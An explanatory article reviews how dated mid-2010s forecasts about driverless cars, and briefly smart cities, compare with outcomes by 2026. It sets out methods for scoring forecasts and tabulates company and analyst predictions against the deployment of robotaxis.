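# The track record of mid-2010s forecasts about driverless cars and smart cities

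## How to check an old technology forecast

Between about 2010 and 2017, carmakers, technology companies, market analysts, government officials and academics published a large number of forecasts that included dates. Many were about driverless cars. Others were about connected devices (objects other than phones and computers that exchange data over a network), smart cities (which use sensors and data systems to run their services) and predictive policing (software that forecasts where crime will occur or who is likely to commit or suffer it). Most of the dates have now passed, so readers can compare the forecasts with the outcomes. The comparison is useful to anyone now trying to guess when advanced AI will arrive, because the driverless car is an obvious precedent.

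The four subjects boomed together largely because they drew on the same technical advances. *The real-time city* (Kitchin, 2013) attributed the flood of new data about cities to mobile internet, software embedded in ordinary machines, affordable storage and new methods of analysis. *The most hyped emerging technology of 2015* (Korosec, 2015) reported that the market-research firm Gartner had placed autonomous vehicles at the top of its "hype cycle", a yearly chart of expectations about new technologies, next to the Internet of Things (connected devices). Gartner credited better sensors, artificial intelligence and cloud computing. *Gauging investment in self-driving cars*, from the Brookings think tank, counted more than 160 deals between August 2014 and June 2017, totalling almost $80 billion. Companies competing at that scale have good reason to tell investors and customers when they expect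 their products to be ready. According to *The hype cycle of autonomous vehicles* (Bellis, 2019), the mood soured during 2018, so 2017 is a sensible year to stop collecting forecasts.

### What the levels of driving automation mean

A forecast about "driverless cars" could refer to several different machines. People usually tell them apart with a scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued in January 2014. It runs from Level 0, where the human does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car does, and the levels between depend on how the human and the car divide the driving.

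At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road throughout. An example is a commuter using lane centring and adaptive cruise control together on the motorway. At Level 3 the car does all the driving in some conditions, and the human must take over when the car signals. At Level 4 the car drives itself within set limits and, if something fails, brings itself to a safe stop without help from the passenger. The familiar example is a robotaxi, which carries the public with nobody in the driver's seat, but only on certain streets, at certain hours and in certain weather. At Level 5 the car can drive anywhere, and in any conditions, that an ordinary competent driver could manage. An imaginary example is a family car that carries a sleeping passenger from a city flat to a farm on a wet night, including a last mile on a lane with no markings.

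Forecasts that use SAE levels of driving automation are hard to check for two reasons. First, the limits on where a vehicle can operate matter as much as its level. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) notes that driverless shuttles on enclosed tracks at airports have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, so a 2015 forecast that "Level 4 vehicles will carry passengers by 2020" would have been true when it was made. Second, no test exists for a car's level. The manufacturer assigns it according to what the system is designed to do, so a prototype designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while an employee sits behind the wheel ready to take over. A company could truthfully announce Level 4 cars on public roads years before it let one drive without that employee.

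### Capability, deployment and adoption

Capability means a technology works, deployment means someone offers it to users, and adoption means many people use it. A chief executive can conflate all three in a single sentence.

In an invented example, an analyst writes in 2014 that "by 2020 machines will fold the laundry in a third of homes." In 2018 a laboratory demonstrates a machine that can fold a mixed basket of washing without help, and in 2019 a manufacturer puts it on sale for the price of a small car. At the end of 2020, one home in five hundred has one. The analyst was right about capability, two years early, and right about deployment, but overestimated adoption by a factor of more than 160. A friendly reviewer could count the forecast as a success by citing the laboratory result, while an unfriendly one could count it as a failure by citing how few homes have the machine.

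Checking a forecast requires a resolution criterion, a stated test that decides whether the forecast came true. "A third of homes" is a good criterion, but "Laundry folding will be transformed" is not. If the forecaster gave no criterion, the person checking has to supply one and should say so, because the choice may change the verdict. For driverless cars, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, drew a usable line between testing and deployment in its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016). Under that policy, deployment begins when members of the public who do not work for the developer operate the vehicle.

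The stages also move at different speeds. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has scored his own dated predictions every January since 2019, thinks much bad forecasting comes from confusing these speeds. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) separates the speeds of new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the wider economy, and complains that people treat them as interchangeable.

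### Measuring how late

When a forecaster named a year and the event did eventually happen, the simplest measure of the error is the schedule overrun ratio. It is the time the event actually took, counted from the day of the forecast, divided by the time forecast:

ratio = (year it happened − year of the forecast) ÷ (year predicted − year of the forecast)

If someone forecast in 2015 that an event would happen in 2020, and it happened in 2025, it took ten years instead of five, so the ratio of actual to forecast time is 2. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, and a ratio below 1 means the event came early.

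An event that still has not happened gives only a lower bound on the ratio. If the same 2015 forecast were still unfulfilled in 2026, eleven years would have passed instead of the forecast five, so the ratio would be at least 2.2, and this bound would rise by 0.2 each year. Leaving such cases out because they have no final ratio makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, since these are the worst cases. For example, of three 2015 forecasts for 2020, one might come true in 2021 (a ratio of 1.2) and one in 2023 (1.6), while the third might still be unfulfilled in 2026 (at least 2.2). The two finished cases average 1.4. Including the third at its lower bound raises the average to about 1.7, and that average can only rise. The median is 1.6 whenever the third event happens, which is a good reason to report medians.

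The same delay produces a higher ratio for a short forecast than for a long one. An event that arrives two years late scores 3 if the forecaster allowed one year and 1.2 if the forecaster allowed ten, so the delay in years belongs next to the ratio. Korosec reported Gartner's 2015 view that autonomous vehicles were five to ten years from mainstream adoption. A range like that yields two ratios, one from each end, and the later end always gives the lower ratio, which favors the forecaster.

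### Scoring a probability

Forecasts that state a probability should be scored differently. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed for rain forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster in 2015 gave an 80% chance that some city would have a driverless bus line by 2020. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the line opened in time and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it did not. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way. A single score is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, because even a sensible forecaster who gives 80% should be wrong one time in five. The usual practice is therefore to average over many forecasts.

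The Brier score squares each error so that forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 70%. Stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Stating 100% to sound bold gives 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30, which is worse. Without the squares, stating 70% would score 0.42 on average and stating 100% would score 0.30, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating. Kolassa warns against the unsquared version in *The Brier score and its decomposition* because it rewards people for always saying 0 or 1.

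The original paper also contains the standard against which to judge a score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gave ten forecasts of rain or no rain, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19. A person with no skill at telling one day from another could have done no better than to say 30% every time, and would have scored 0.42. (Brier's version adds up the error on "rain" and the error on "no rain", so that it runs from 0 to 2. On the 0-to-1 version used for the driverless bus, the figures are 0.095 and 0.21.)

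That 30% is a base rate, which is how often something happens across a set of past cases, called the reference class. People rarely argue about the reference class for rain, since previous days in the same place will do. For a new technology, many classes are possible. A carmaker's 2015 promise of a driverless car by 2020 could go in a class with the launch dates of ordinary new models, with past machines that had to be proved safe before the public could use them, or with earlier promises from AI researchers. If carmakers hit, say, nine launch dates in ten while AI researchers hit one promise in ten, the first class would suggest that the car was likely to arrive on time, and the last that it was not. No formula picks the right class, so whoever chooses one ought to explain why.

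Brier scores require probabilities, and most mid-2010s forecasts had none. One could read "will be on sale by 2020" as a claim of 100% and give it a 1, the worst possible score, when it failed, but few of the speakers would have accepted that reading. Brier scores are therefore useful mainly for forecasting tournaments and for the few people who gave probabilities.

### Forecasts that something will not happen yet

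Brooks sorts his predictions under three headings: "by" a year, "not in my lifetime" (which for him means not before 2050) and "no earlier than" a year. A no-earlier-than forecast needs separate treatment because only an early arrival can prove it wrong. If Brooks had predicted that a machine would come no earlier than 2022, its arrival in 2021 would prove the forecast wrong, but arrival in 2022 or 2040, or no arrival at all, would not. The forecast gives no expected date, so you can't calculate an overrun ratio.

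A forecast that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year is easy to get right. In 2015, "no earlier than 2100" was a safe prediction about nearly anything, but not an informative one. In a period when most technologies ran late, a habitual pessimist could have a perfect record without knowing anything about cars. One check is to compare the forecast with what other people were predicting at the time. "No earlier than 2022" is somewhat informative when companies are promising 2019, but barely so when everyone else expects 2030. Another check is to measure the gap between the stated year and the event. Brooks does this roughly, by marking his predictions as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. He concludes that he was a little too optimistic overall, even though many readers in 2018 had thought he was a pessimist.

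### Three ways an audit goes wrong

Failed forecasts are quoted more often than accurate ones, because a confident date that proved wrong makes a better anecdote than a correct prediction of slow progress. If forecasters made 100 predictions and 60 came true, but journalists quoted 30 of the failures and only 5 of the successes, a reader who collected the quotations ten years later would find that 86% of the forecasts were wrong, when the real figure was 40%. Companies do the opposite and republish their successful predictions. The only real protection against this selection is a list fixed before the outcomes were known. Brooks published his whole list on 1 January 2018, has not changed the wording of the predictions since, and reviews it every year. Even that does not remove selection entirely, since the forecaster decides what goes on the list. Brooks says he almost included a prediction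 that the price of Bitcoin would collapse, but dropped it because he had no expertise in the subject. That was sensible, but it also kept a prediction that would probably have failed off his scorecard.

A second problem is that the meanings of terms change. SAE International now advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it for cars with no driver present, cars in which nobody is doing the driving, and cars in which the machine does any part of the driving. According to Brooks, the term once meant a car, probably a family's own, that needed neither a driver on board nor a remote driver, but now means a taxi service without a driver in the car. These services may still rely on remote staff who advise a car when it is unsure. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, Google's sister company, held up junctions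 partly because too many of them requested human confirmation at once. Brooks has added a category, "hemming and hawing", for predictions that seem to have come true while people behind the scenes do some of the work. Whether such a service fulfils a 2015 forecast of self-driving cars depends on what the forecaster meant by the term, which forecasters often did not specify.

Even the numbered levels of driving automation have changed meaning. In May 2013 the U.S. Department of Transportation announced a scale that stopped at Level 4, which it called full self-driving for an entire trip, and gave Google's car as an example of Level 3. The regulator still used that scale in a January 2016 update (NHTSA, 2016) and didn't switch to SAE's until September. A 2015 forecast of "Level 4 by 2020" from an American official may therefore have meant something close to today's Level 5. Forecasts about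 "smart cities" are even harder to check. Kitchin found the term used both for a city full of sensors and for a city whose economy runs on clever and enterprising people, and there is no agreed test for which cities qualify under either meaning.

The third trap is to treat every announcement as a belief. Bellis recalls that in late 2017 Tesla was taking advance orders for a "full self-driving" upgrade, and a seller in that position benefits from a near date whatever its engineers think. *Smart cities as corporate storytelling* (Söderström, Paasche and Klauser, 2014) reports that IBM's "smarter cities" campaign cost $100 million, followed internal studies that had identified cities as a huge untapped market, and was aimed more at managers who could approve a purchase than at technical experts. Other dates are targets. A manager may set 2020 as the goal to keep a team moving while privately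 giving it a 30% chance. If the date slips, the public statement, read as a certainty, earns a Brier score of 1, while the private belief earns 0.09. An audit can score only what people said in public, which is a fair measure of how far to trust public statements but weak evidence that people inside the companies were poor judges. A reader who wants to know what the engineers expected has to look for cases where they stood to lose something by being wrong, such as a bet.

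## The dates carmakers and technology companies gave for driverless cars

People usually remember companies' promises about driverless cars as a name and a year, such as Ford and 2021. The original statements often included a condition that later retellings dropped, or did not specify the level of automation, the place or the number of cars.

### The original wording

In September 2012 California's governor went to Google's headquarters to sign a law on testing self-driving cars. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said there that you could "count on one hand the number of years" until everyday people could experience the technology. That makes 2017 the latest date, though "experience" could cover a free ride with an engineer at the wheel. *Google Is Known for Setting Ambitious Targets for Itself*, a news report from the event, also records that Brin was reluctant to "overpromise". Google's cars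 had covered about 300,000 miles by then, and the longest stretch without a driver having to step in for safety was about 50,000 miles, which Brin said was not good enough.

Chris Urmson, who ran Google's car project, gave several dates in 2015 for different milestones. In January, Urmson expected real people to be using the cars on public roads in two to five years, but only as test vehicles, according to the Associated Press in *Google Expects Driverless Cars In 2-5 Years* (2015). The same day, Urmson also said the first fully autonomous vehicles would be ready for production within five years, and Reuters, in *Google partners with auto suppliers on self-driving car* (2015), gave the aim as bringing cars to market by 2020. In October, Urmson indicated that people could buy one in about four years, as Levin (2015) reported in *Google's self-driving cars are coming sooner than you think*.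 Urmson presented his best-known line, about a son who should never need a driving licence, as a goal, saying at that year's TED conference that the team was "committed" to it, MyJoyOnline reported.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, shortened his forecasts for driverless cars between 2014 and 2016. In October 2014 he thought that in five or six years you could "get in the car, go to sleep and wake up at your destination" (Business Insider, *ELON MUSK*). In December 2015 he said the wait would be "approximately two years" (Korosec, 2015, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*). He meant a car less likely to crash than a person, and he expected regulators to need at least another year, and in some places five or more. A month later he tweeted that in about two years an owner in Los Angeles could summon a car from New York (Fortune, 2016). In October 2016 he expected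 a Tesla to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 "without the need for a single touch" on the wheel (News Sniffer's copy of *Elon Musk says fully self-driving Tesla cars already being built*). Fehrenbacher (2016) reported his claim that every car Tesla was then making already had Level 5 capability, with software validation and regulatory approval still to come.

The carmakers were vaguer at first. Nissan (2013) announced that it would be ready with multiple commercially viable "Autonomous Drive" vehicles by 2020, without giving a level. The announcement also promised independence to elderly and disabled people, which suggests a car that needs no driver. Less than a year later Nissan's chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, said that the 2020 car would not be fully autonomous, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Nissan's driverless car?*

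In a press release dated 16 August 2016, Ford said it intended to have a high-volume Level 4 vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals in a commercial ride service in 2021 (reprinted by Electrek in *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021*, 2016). Ford was then expanding its test fleet to about 30 cars.

General Motors told investors on 30 November 2017 that it planned to launch fleets of robotaxis in several dense urban areas in 2019. Insurance Journal's *GM Plans Fleets of Autonomous Robo-Taxis by 2019* (2017) reported that GM's president, Dan Ammann, thought one such car could eventually bring in several hundred thousand dollars over its life, against about $30,000 for an ordinary GM car. Ammann began his forecast with the condition "If we continue on our current rate of change", which The Drive quoted in *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous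 Ride-Sharing Service in 2019* but most later lists of failed predictions leave out.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, said in December 2015 that the public could ride in its driverless cars within three years and that mass production would begin within five, according to Caixin's *Baidu Says Public Can Try Driverless Cars within Three Years* (2015). *Baidu Again Promises Its Driverless Cars Are Coming Soon* (Cendrowski, 2016) reports that Baidu's finance chief again said three years and five years nine months later. Cendrowski took this as a repeat of the 2018 and 2020 targets, but three and five years from the date of the remark would be 2019 and 2021.

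John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, made the boldest claim about scale. In a September 2016 essay, reprinted as *Lyft Co-Founder*, he forecast that driverless cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years and that private car ownership would "all-but end" in major US cities by 2025. He also forecast driverless cars on fixed routes in 2017 and on changeable routes below 25 mph in 2018, as Engadget summarised in *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016).

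In August 2016, MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* pointed out that driverless cars had also been predicted to be five years away in 2012, 2014 and 2015. It still suggested that 2021 might be different, because the date now came from Ford and BMW, and carmakers knew how to mass-produce cars and had the most to lose.

### The promises against the outcomes

The overrun ratios in the table are based on whole calendar years, and "at least" marks a promise that was still unfulfilled at the start of 2026. A promise of a ride service counts as fulfilled once the public can ride with nobody in the driver's seat.

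| Speaker and date | Date given | Promise | What existed on that date | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, Google, September 2012 | 2017 | "Ordinary people" can experience the cars; no level, place or scale | Selected Phoenix residents riding with staff at the wheel | 1.6 (open driverless service, 2020) |
| Nissan, August 2013 | 2020 | Multiple "Autonomous Drive" models; no level | Hands-off motorway driving with the driver watching (Level 2) | 1 or less if Level 2 counts; otherwise at least 1.9 |
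| Musk, Tesla, October 2014 | 2019 or 2020 | Sleep in the car until it arrives | Level 2 driver assistance | At least 2.0 |
| Urmson, Google, January 2015 | 2020 | Fully autonomous vehicles ready for production | Driverless taxis in part of the Phoenix area; no car for sale | 1.0 as a taxi service; at least 2.2 as a car to buy |
| Baidu, December 2015 | 2018 | Public rides in driverless cars | Test cars, and minibuses in parks | 2.0 (Beijing, 2021) |
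| Musk, Tesla, December 2015 | 2017 | "Complete autonomy", safer than a person | Level 2 driver assistance | At least 5.5 |
| Ford, August 2016 | 2021 | High-volume Level 4 car in a ride service | Test cars carrying Lyft passengers in Miami, staff at the wheel | At least 2.0; programme closed |
| Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | 2021 | Most Lyft rides across the US | Small pilots | At least 2.0 |
| Musk, Tesla, October 2016 | 2017 | Los Angeles to New York without a touch | No such drive | At least 10 |
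| GM, November 2017 | 2019 | Commercial fleets in several dense cities | Test cars with staff at the wheel | 2.5 (paid rides in San Francisco, 2022); programme closed |

If each ambiguous promise is given its stricter reading, the median event took at least twice as long as the company had said. Removing Musk's three statements does not change that figure. The promises counted here are ones that journalists still quote, though, so they were probably less accurate than the average company forecast of the period.

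The forecasts by Brin, Nissan and Urmson look much more accurate when read generously. Google's car project, which became Waymo in 2016, began carrying volunteers around the Phoenix suburbs in April 2017, so some ordinary people "experienced" the technology within Brin's five years. Urmson's two-to-five-year forecast for the use of test vehicles came true near the early end of that range. But the car that Urmson expected to be on sale in 2019 has not appeared, because Waymo sells rides instead. Readers who disagree about whether Urmson's forecast was accurate may be quoting different interviews.

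The ratio of 10 for Musk's coast-to-coast drive is partly due to rounding. October 2016 to December 2017 is about fourteen months, not one year, and counting in months gives a ratio of at least 8. Both figures take "on its own" literally, so a trip with an owner supervising would not count. Musk's earlier, longer estimates were more accurate than the later ones, which Musk made when Tesla had more experience of the problem. In January 2015 Musk told a conference that unclear federal rules might hold self-driving cars back until 2022 or 2023. That was still too early, but it gives a lower bound of only about 1.4 to 1.6.

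Zimmer's lower bound of 2.0 understates how far off his forecast was, because he promised adoption and nothing close to it is in sight. Driverless rides did come to San Francisco, Lyft's home city, but a rival, Waymo, provided them. Waymo passed Lyft's market share there in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026). Private car ownership was supposed to have all but ended in big American cities by that year, and it plainly had not.

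### Forecasts that came close

Honda said in 2017 that it would have a Level 3 car on the market by 2020. The car, a version of its Legend saloon, arrived in March 2021, and Gizmodo Australia congratulated Honda on being only three months late. Honda took about 1.3 times as long as it had forecast, counting in whole years, and less than that counting in months. In 2019, *The Self-Driving Car Timeline*, from the research firm Emerj, had suggested that Honda's 2020 goal for motorway driving might be "too lofty".

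But Honda had promised much less than Ford. Its system drove the car only in slow motorway traffic, and the company leased 100 cars with it, all in Japan. Level 3 has not caught on since. The IEA dates Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system to 2021, but the company dropped it from its latest model update in early 2026 in favour of a Level 2 system that works in more places. BMW reportedly plans to do the same.

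Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, made a more accurate forecast in 2016. He said that nobody was close to Level 5, but that a number of companies would very likely have Level 4 cars operating in specific areas within a decade. By 2026 several companies were running such services, and the IEA reported that Level 5 was "not currently in sight". Unlike the other forecasts, Pratt's stated a limit on where the cars would work and allowed enough time.

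Pratt's view may have been more common among car executives than the headlines suggested. Levin wrote in October 2015 that most of them put a commercial autonomous car a decade or more away, yet within a year Ford and BMW had both named 2021. Max Warburton, an analyst at Bernstein Research, offered one explanation in 2019, writing that people had told car bosses "day in and day out" that they were dinosaurs and had worn them down. Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?* quotes the remark. If Warburton was right, the carmakers' dates were partly a reaction to Silicon Valley's, and their agreement on 2020 or 2021 was weaker evidence for those dates than it seemed.

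Urmson's forecasts also improved after he left Google to co-found the self-driving company Aurora. In a 2019 interview carried in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, he said he expected small-scale deployment of a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years, and that it would be 30 to 50 years before they were everywhere. The IEA's figures imply fewer than 4,000 robotaxis worldwide at the end of 2024, so his five-year forecast was about right.

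### What became of the programmes

Ford scaled back its plans in stages. It had put $1 billion into a start-up called Argo AI in 2017, but in early 2019 its new chief executive, Jim Hackett, conceded, "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles." Ford kept the 2021 date but planned a more limited car. By late 2019 Argo's chief executive was describing one that would operate only in one area of a city, have a capped top speed and not be for sale. Argo's cars had never carried the public without staff on board when Ford and Volkswagen, which had bought into the company, shut it down in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion.

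GM got further before it gave up. It had bought the start-up Cruise in 2016. Ammann, who was running Cruise by 2019, postponed that year's launch, saying that the company needed many more testing miles before it could run a driverless service in San Francisco. GM met its promise late and in a narrower form when Cruise began charging for driverless rides there in June 2022. Cruise had reached Phoenix and Austin by the end of that year. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended its permits. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

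Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in December 2020, less than three years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber now offers driverless rides in Waymo's cars through its app in Austin and Atlanta.

Tesla is the only company in the table that missed its dates but has not given up. After the 2017 date passed, Musk moved the date for full autonomy to the end of 2020. Tesla opened a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat, and the IEA's 2026 review still listed the company as lacking Level 4 approval.

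MIT Technology Review's argument that the carmakers' involvement made the dates more credible has not held up. Carmakers could make the vehicles in volume, but they had no self-driving systems to put in them. Ford and GM closed their programmes, while the technology companies Waymo and Baidu now run two of the largest services.

### Driverless services in late 2026

The IEA counted about 8,000 robotaxis in around 20 cities at the end of 2025, more than double the figure a year earlier. Nearly all the commercial services were in China and the United States, with others in Dubai and Abu Dhabi. Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai led in China. Baidu said in 2025 that it could build its latest robotaxi for under $30,000, while a Waymo car costs around $70,000.

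Waymo grew slowly at first, then quickly. It began charging for rides in Phoenix in December 2018 with staff still at the wheel, and opened a driverless service to the general public there in October 2020. Over roughly the next five years it added San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. On 24 February 2026 it admitted its first public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, initially by invitation, which brought it to ten metropolitan areas, as Waymo announced in *Ready to Ride*. By September, after launches in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, it was in 14.

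Waymo's fleet is concentrated in its older markets. According to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), Waymo had at least 3,800 cars by September 2026, and about seven in ten were in the San Francisco area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Houston had a little over 50 cars, covering 50 square miles. Counting cities therefore overstates how widely the service has spread. Herger's estimate of 4 million rides a month looks too high, because it assigns 1.4 million to the San Francisco Bay Area alone, which is close to the total for all of California.

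Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data that Hubbard (2026) reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That was about 50% more than in September 2025. Over the third quarter as a whole, however, rides fell 3% from the previous quarter while miles driven rose 18%, and 47.9% of those miles were driven without a rider, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand or that Waymo was positioning cars for new areas, but the data don't show which. Remote staff still helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, about four times per hundred rides.

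Waymo has twice had to take its cars off freeways in 2026. The first pause lasted more than two months, until the end of July, and Hubbard notes that the summer dip in California rides coincided with it. On 11 November California barred the cars from its freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept running on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). None of the dated promises mentioned the risk that even the leading service could suddenly lose part of its service area.

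Waymo is still making forecasts. In its February announcement, co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said the company was on track for more than one million rides a week by the end of 2026. In mid-November, Fortune put the number of weekly rides at just over half a million.

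## What analysts, officials and academics forecast for driverless cars

Market researchers, government ministers and university engineers mostly did not need to impress investors, as carmakers did, so their forecasts might have served as a check on the companies' predicted dates. A few did, but the most widely quoted forecasts came from research firms and consultancies that took much of their evidence from the companies themselves.

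### Market research firms

The most repeated figure was 10 million self-driving cars by 2020, which Business Insider's analysts published around 2015. The Drive's *Study Claims 10 Million Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road* quotes their definition of a self-driving car as any car that can accelerate, brake and steer "with limited or no driver interaction". This includes cars with Level 2 driver assistance. The analysts did not expect fully autonomous cars before 2019, and thought even those would need a person behind the wheel, if only for legal reasons.

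Later writers repeated the figure without its definition. The World Economic Forum (2017) gave it as 10 million self-driving cars, as did Stanford Magazine's *In Two Years, There Could Be 10 Million Self-Driving Cars*. On the original definition, the forecast was probably about right. *Autonomous Vehicles: Timeline and Roadmap Ahead* (World Economic Forum and Boston Consulting Group, 2025) estimates that a third of new cars sold worldwide in 2023 had Level 2 systems. That is roughly 25 million cars, so 10 million on the road by 2020 is believable. At the end of 2020, however, the public could ride in cars that needed no driver in part of the Phoenix area and hardly anywhere else.

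In January 2014 IHS, a firm that sells data to the car industry, forecast sales of 230,000 self-driving cars in 2025 and 11.8 million in 2035, according to AI Online's *Self-Driving Cars Moving into the Industry’s Driver’s Seat*. By June 2016 it had raised those figures to nearly 600,000 and 21 million, as Korosec (2016) reported in *Autonomous Car Sales Will Hit 21 Million by 2035, IHS Says*. Korosec's article at one point describes the 21 million as cars on the world's roads, but the figure has to be one year's sales, because 600,000 growing at IHS's rate of 43% a year for ten years comes to 21.5 million. IHS must also have meant cars beyond Level 2, because it expected only several thousand autonomous cars in the United States in 2020, and Tesla had already sold far more cars than that with its Autopilot system.

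Gardner Web's *Autonomous Vehicle Sales Forecasted to Top 21 Million Units by 2035* attributes the 2016 increase to a wave of announcements, investments and partnerships by carmakers and technology companies. The agreement between analysts and carmakers that year was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, because the analysts were partly relying on the carmakers' announcements.

Juniper Research, a British firm, forecast much higher numbers. It first predicted 20 million self-driving cars on the road by 2025, according to Clifford (2015) in *There Will Be 20 Million Self-Driving Cars On the Road by 2025*, and Automotive Fleet specified that Juniper meant fully autonomous vehicles. A year later, Juniper expected factories to build 14.5 million self-driving cars in 2025 alone, bringing the total in use to more than 22 million, according to Michell (2016) in *Self-driving cars to reach 14.5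 million by 2025, says new study*.

The target dates for five of these forecasts have passed. The table compares them with the International Energy Agency's count of robotaxis, which were the only cars the public could use with nobody driving. The agency's totals imply that operators added between 4,000 and 8,000 robotaxis during 2025.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Driverless cars in service | Forecast too high by |
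|---|---|---|---|
| IHS, January 2014 | 230,000 sold in 2025 | 4,000 to 8,000 added in 2025 | 29 to 58 times |
| Juniper, December 2015 | 20 million in use by 2025 | About 8,000 at the end of 2025 | 2,500 times |
| IHS, June 2016 | 600,000 sold in 2025 | 4,000 to 8,000 added in 2025 | 75 to 150 times |
| Juniper, December 2016 | 22 million in use by 2025 | About 8,000 at the end of 2025 | 2,750 times |
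| IHS Markit, January 2018 | 51,000 sold in 2021 | Fewer than 4,000 even at the end of 2024 | More than 12 times |

Both firms' forecasts for 2025 became less accurate when they revised them. The last row comes from IHS Markit's *Autonomous Vehicle Sales to Surpass 33 Million Annually in 2040*. At about the same time, IHS Markit told clients to expect thousands of Level 4 cars on ride-hailing platforms by 2019. That forecast looked only a year ahead but was about five years too early. Juniper later forecast 50 million self-driving vehicles by 2026, according to ITS Digest's *Self-Driving Vehicles to Reach 50 Million by 2026*.

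Navigant Research's forecasts are hard to compare because it described the vehicles differently each time. In August 2013 it forecast that annual sales of autonomous vehicles would grow from under 8,000 in 2020 to 95.4 million in 2035, or 75% of all light vehicles sold (press release in The Auto Channel's *Autonomous Vehicles Will Surpass 95 Million in Annual Sales by 2035*, 2013). By December the same 75% referred to cars with "autonomous vehicle features" (The Auto Channel's *Three-Quarters of Vehicles Sold Worldwide by 2035 Will Have Autonomous Features*, 2013). In February 2016 Navigant forecast sales of 129 million "autonomous-capable" vehicles from 2020 to 2035 (The Auto Channel's *129 Million Autonomous-Capable Vehicles Are Expected to Be Sold*, 2016). That sixteen-year total is only a third more than it had earlier forecast for 2035 alone, so Navigant had either cut its forecast drastically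 or counted different cars.

### Consultancies and the year 2030

McKinsey's forecast was more cautious than its reputation suggests. In *Automotive revolution* (2016), McKinsey wrote that up to 15% of new cars sold in 2030 "could be" fully autonomous, once companies and regulators had resolved the technical and legal problems. This was its progressive scenario, in which another 50% of new cars would be highly autonomous. McKinsey interviewed more than 30 industry experts and built its own market model, which it did not publish. It used the American regulator's old scale, on which a robotaxi that cannot leave its city would barely count as fully autonomous.

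Gardner Web's *Study* dropped McKinsey's conditions and stated that fully autonomous vehicles "will account for" 15% of sales. Those conditions made McKinsey's forecast easier to defend, but a forecast that holds only if the hard problems are solved is little help to planners trying to judge when that will happen.

Other forecasts for 2030 were bolder. Bloomberg New Energy Finance, working with McKinsey, thought that four in ten cars in some cities could be autonomous by then. According to Consultancy.eu's *Autonomous vehicles to drive half of kilometres travelled in EU by 2030*, PwC's consulting arm, Strategy&, interviewed 50 managers, academics and analysts in 2017 and concluded that autonomous vehicles would cover half of all the kilometres people travel in the EU by 2030. Yet Strategy& did not expect fully autonomous cars to be available to the public until after 2025, which left at most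 five years to reach that share. The World Economic Forum and Boston Consulting Group now expect Europe to stick to small, controlled pilots until at least 2030.

RethinkX, a think tank that studies technological disruption, made the most extreme forecast. In 2017 it predicted that on-demand autonomous electric cars would provide 95% of US passenger miles by about 2030, within ten years of regulators approving them. According to Stanford Magazine, this meant the number of passenger vehicles on American roads would fall from 247 million in 2020 to 44 million in 2030. RethinkX argued that if shared driverless cars were far cheaper per mile than owning a car, people would stop buying cars and the existing ones would lose their value almost immediately. This shift has not begun. Waymo gives a little over half a million rides a week, and even at ten miles a ride that is less than 0.01% of the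 more than three trillion miles Americans drive in a year.

In 2017 Strategy Analytics, in work for the chipmaker Intel, forecast that the market for Level 5 driving would be worth $800 billion in 2035 and $7 trillion in 2050. Intel publicised the larger number. The forecast covered revenue from services that nobody had yet sold, and the 2050 figure cannot be checked for decades. Boston Consulting Group forecast in 2015 that carmakers would sell 12 million fully autonomous cars a year by 2035, about a tenth of the car market. Its later work for the World Economic Forum cut that share by more than half.

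### Two ministers

Anthony Foxx, the US Transportation Secretary, said in September 2015 that he expected driverless cars to be in use all over the world within ten years. At the end of 2025 people could hail one in only about 20 cities, so whether he was right depends on what "all over the world" means. His forecast was closer than those of most analysts because he named no quantity.

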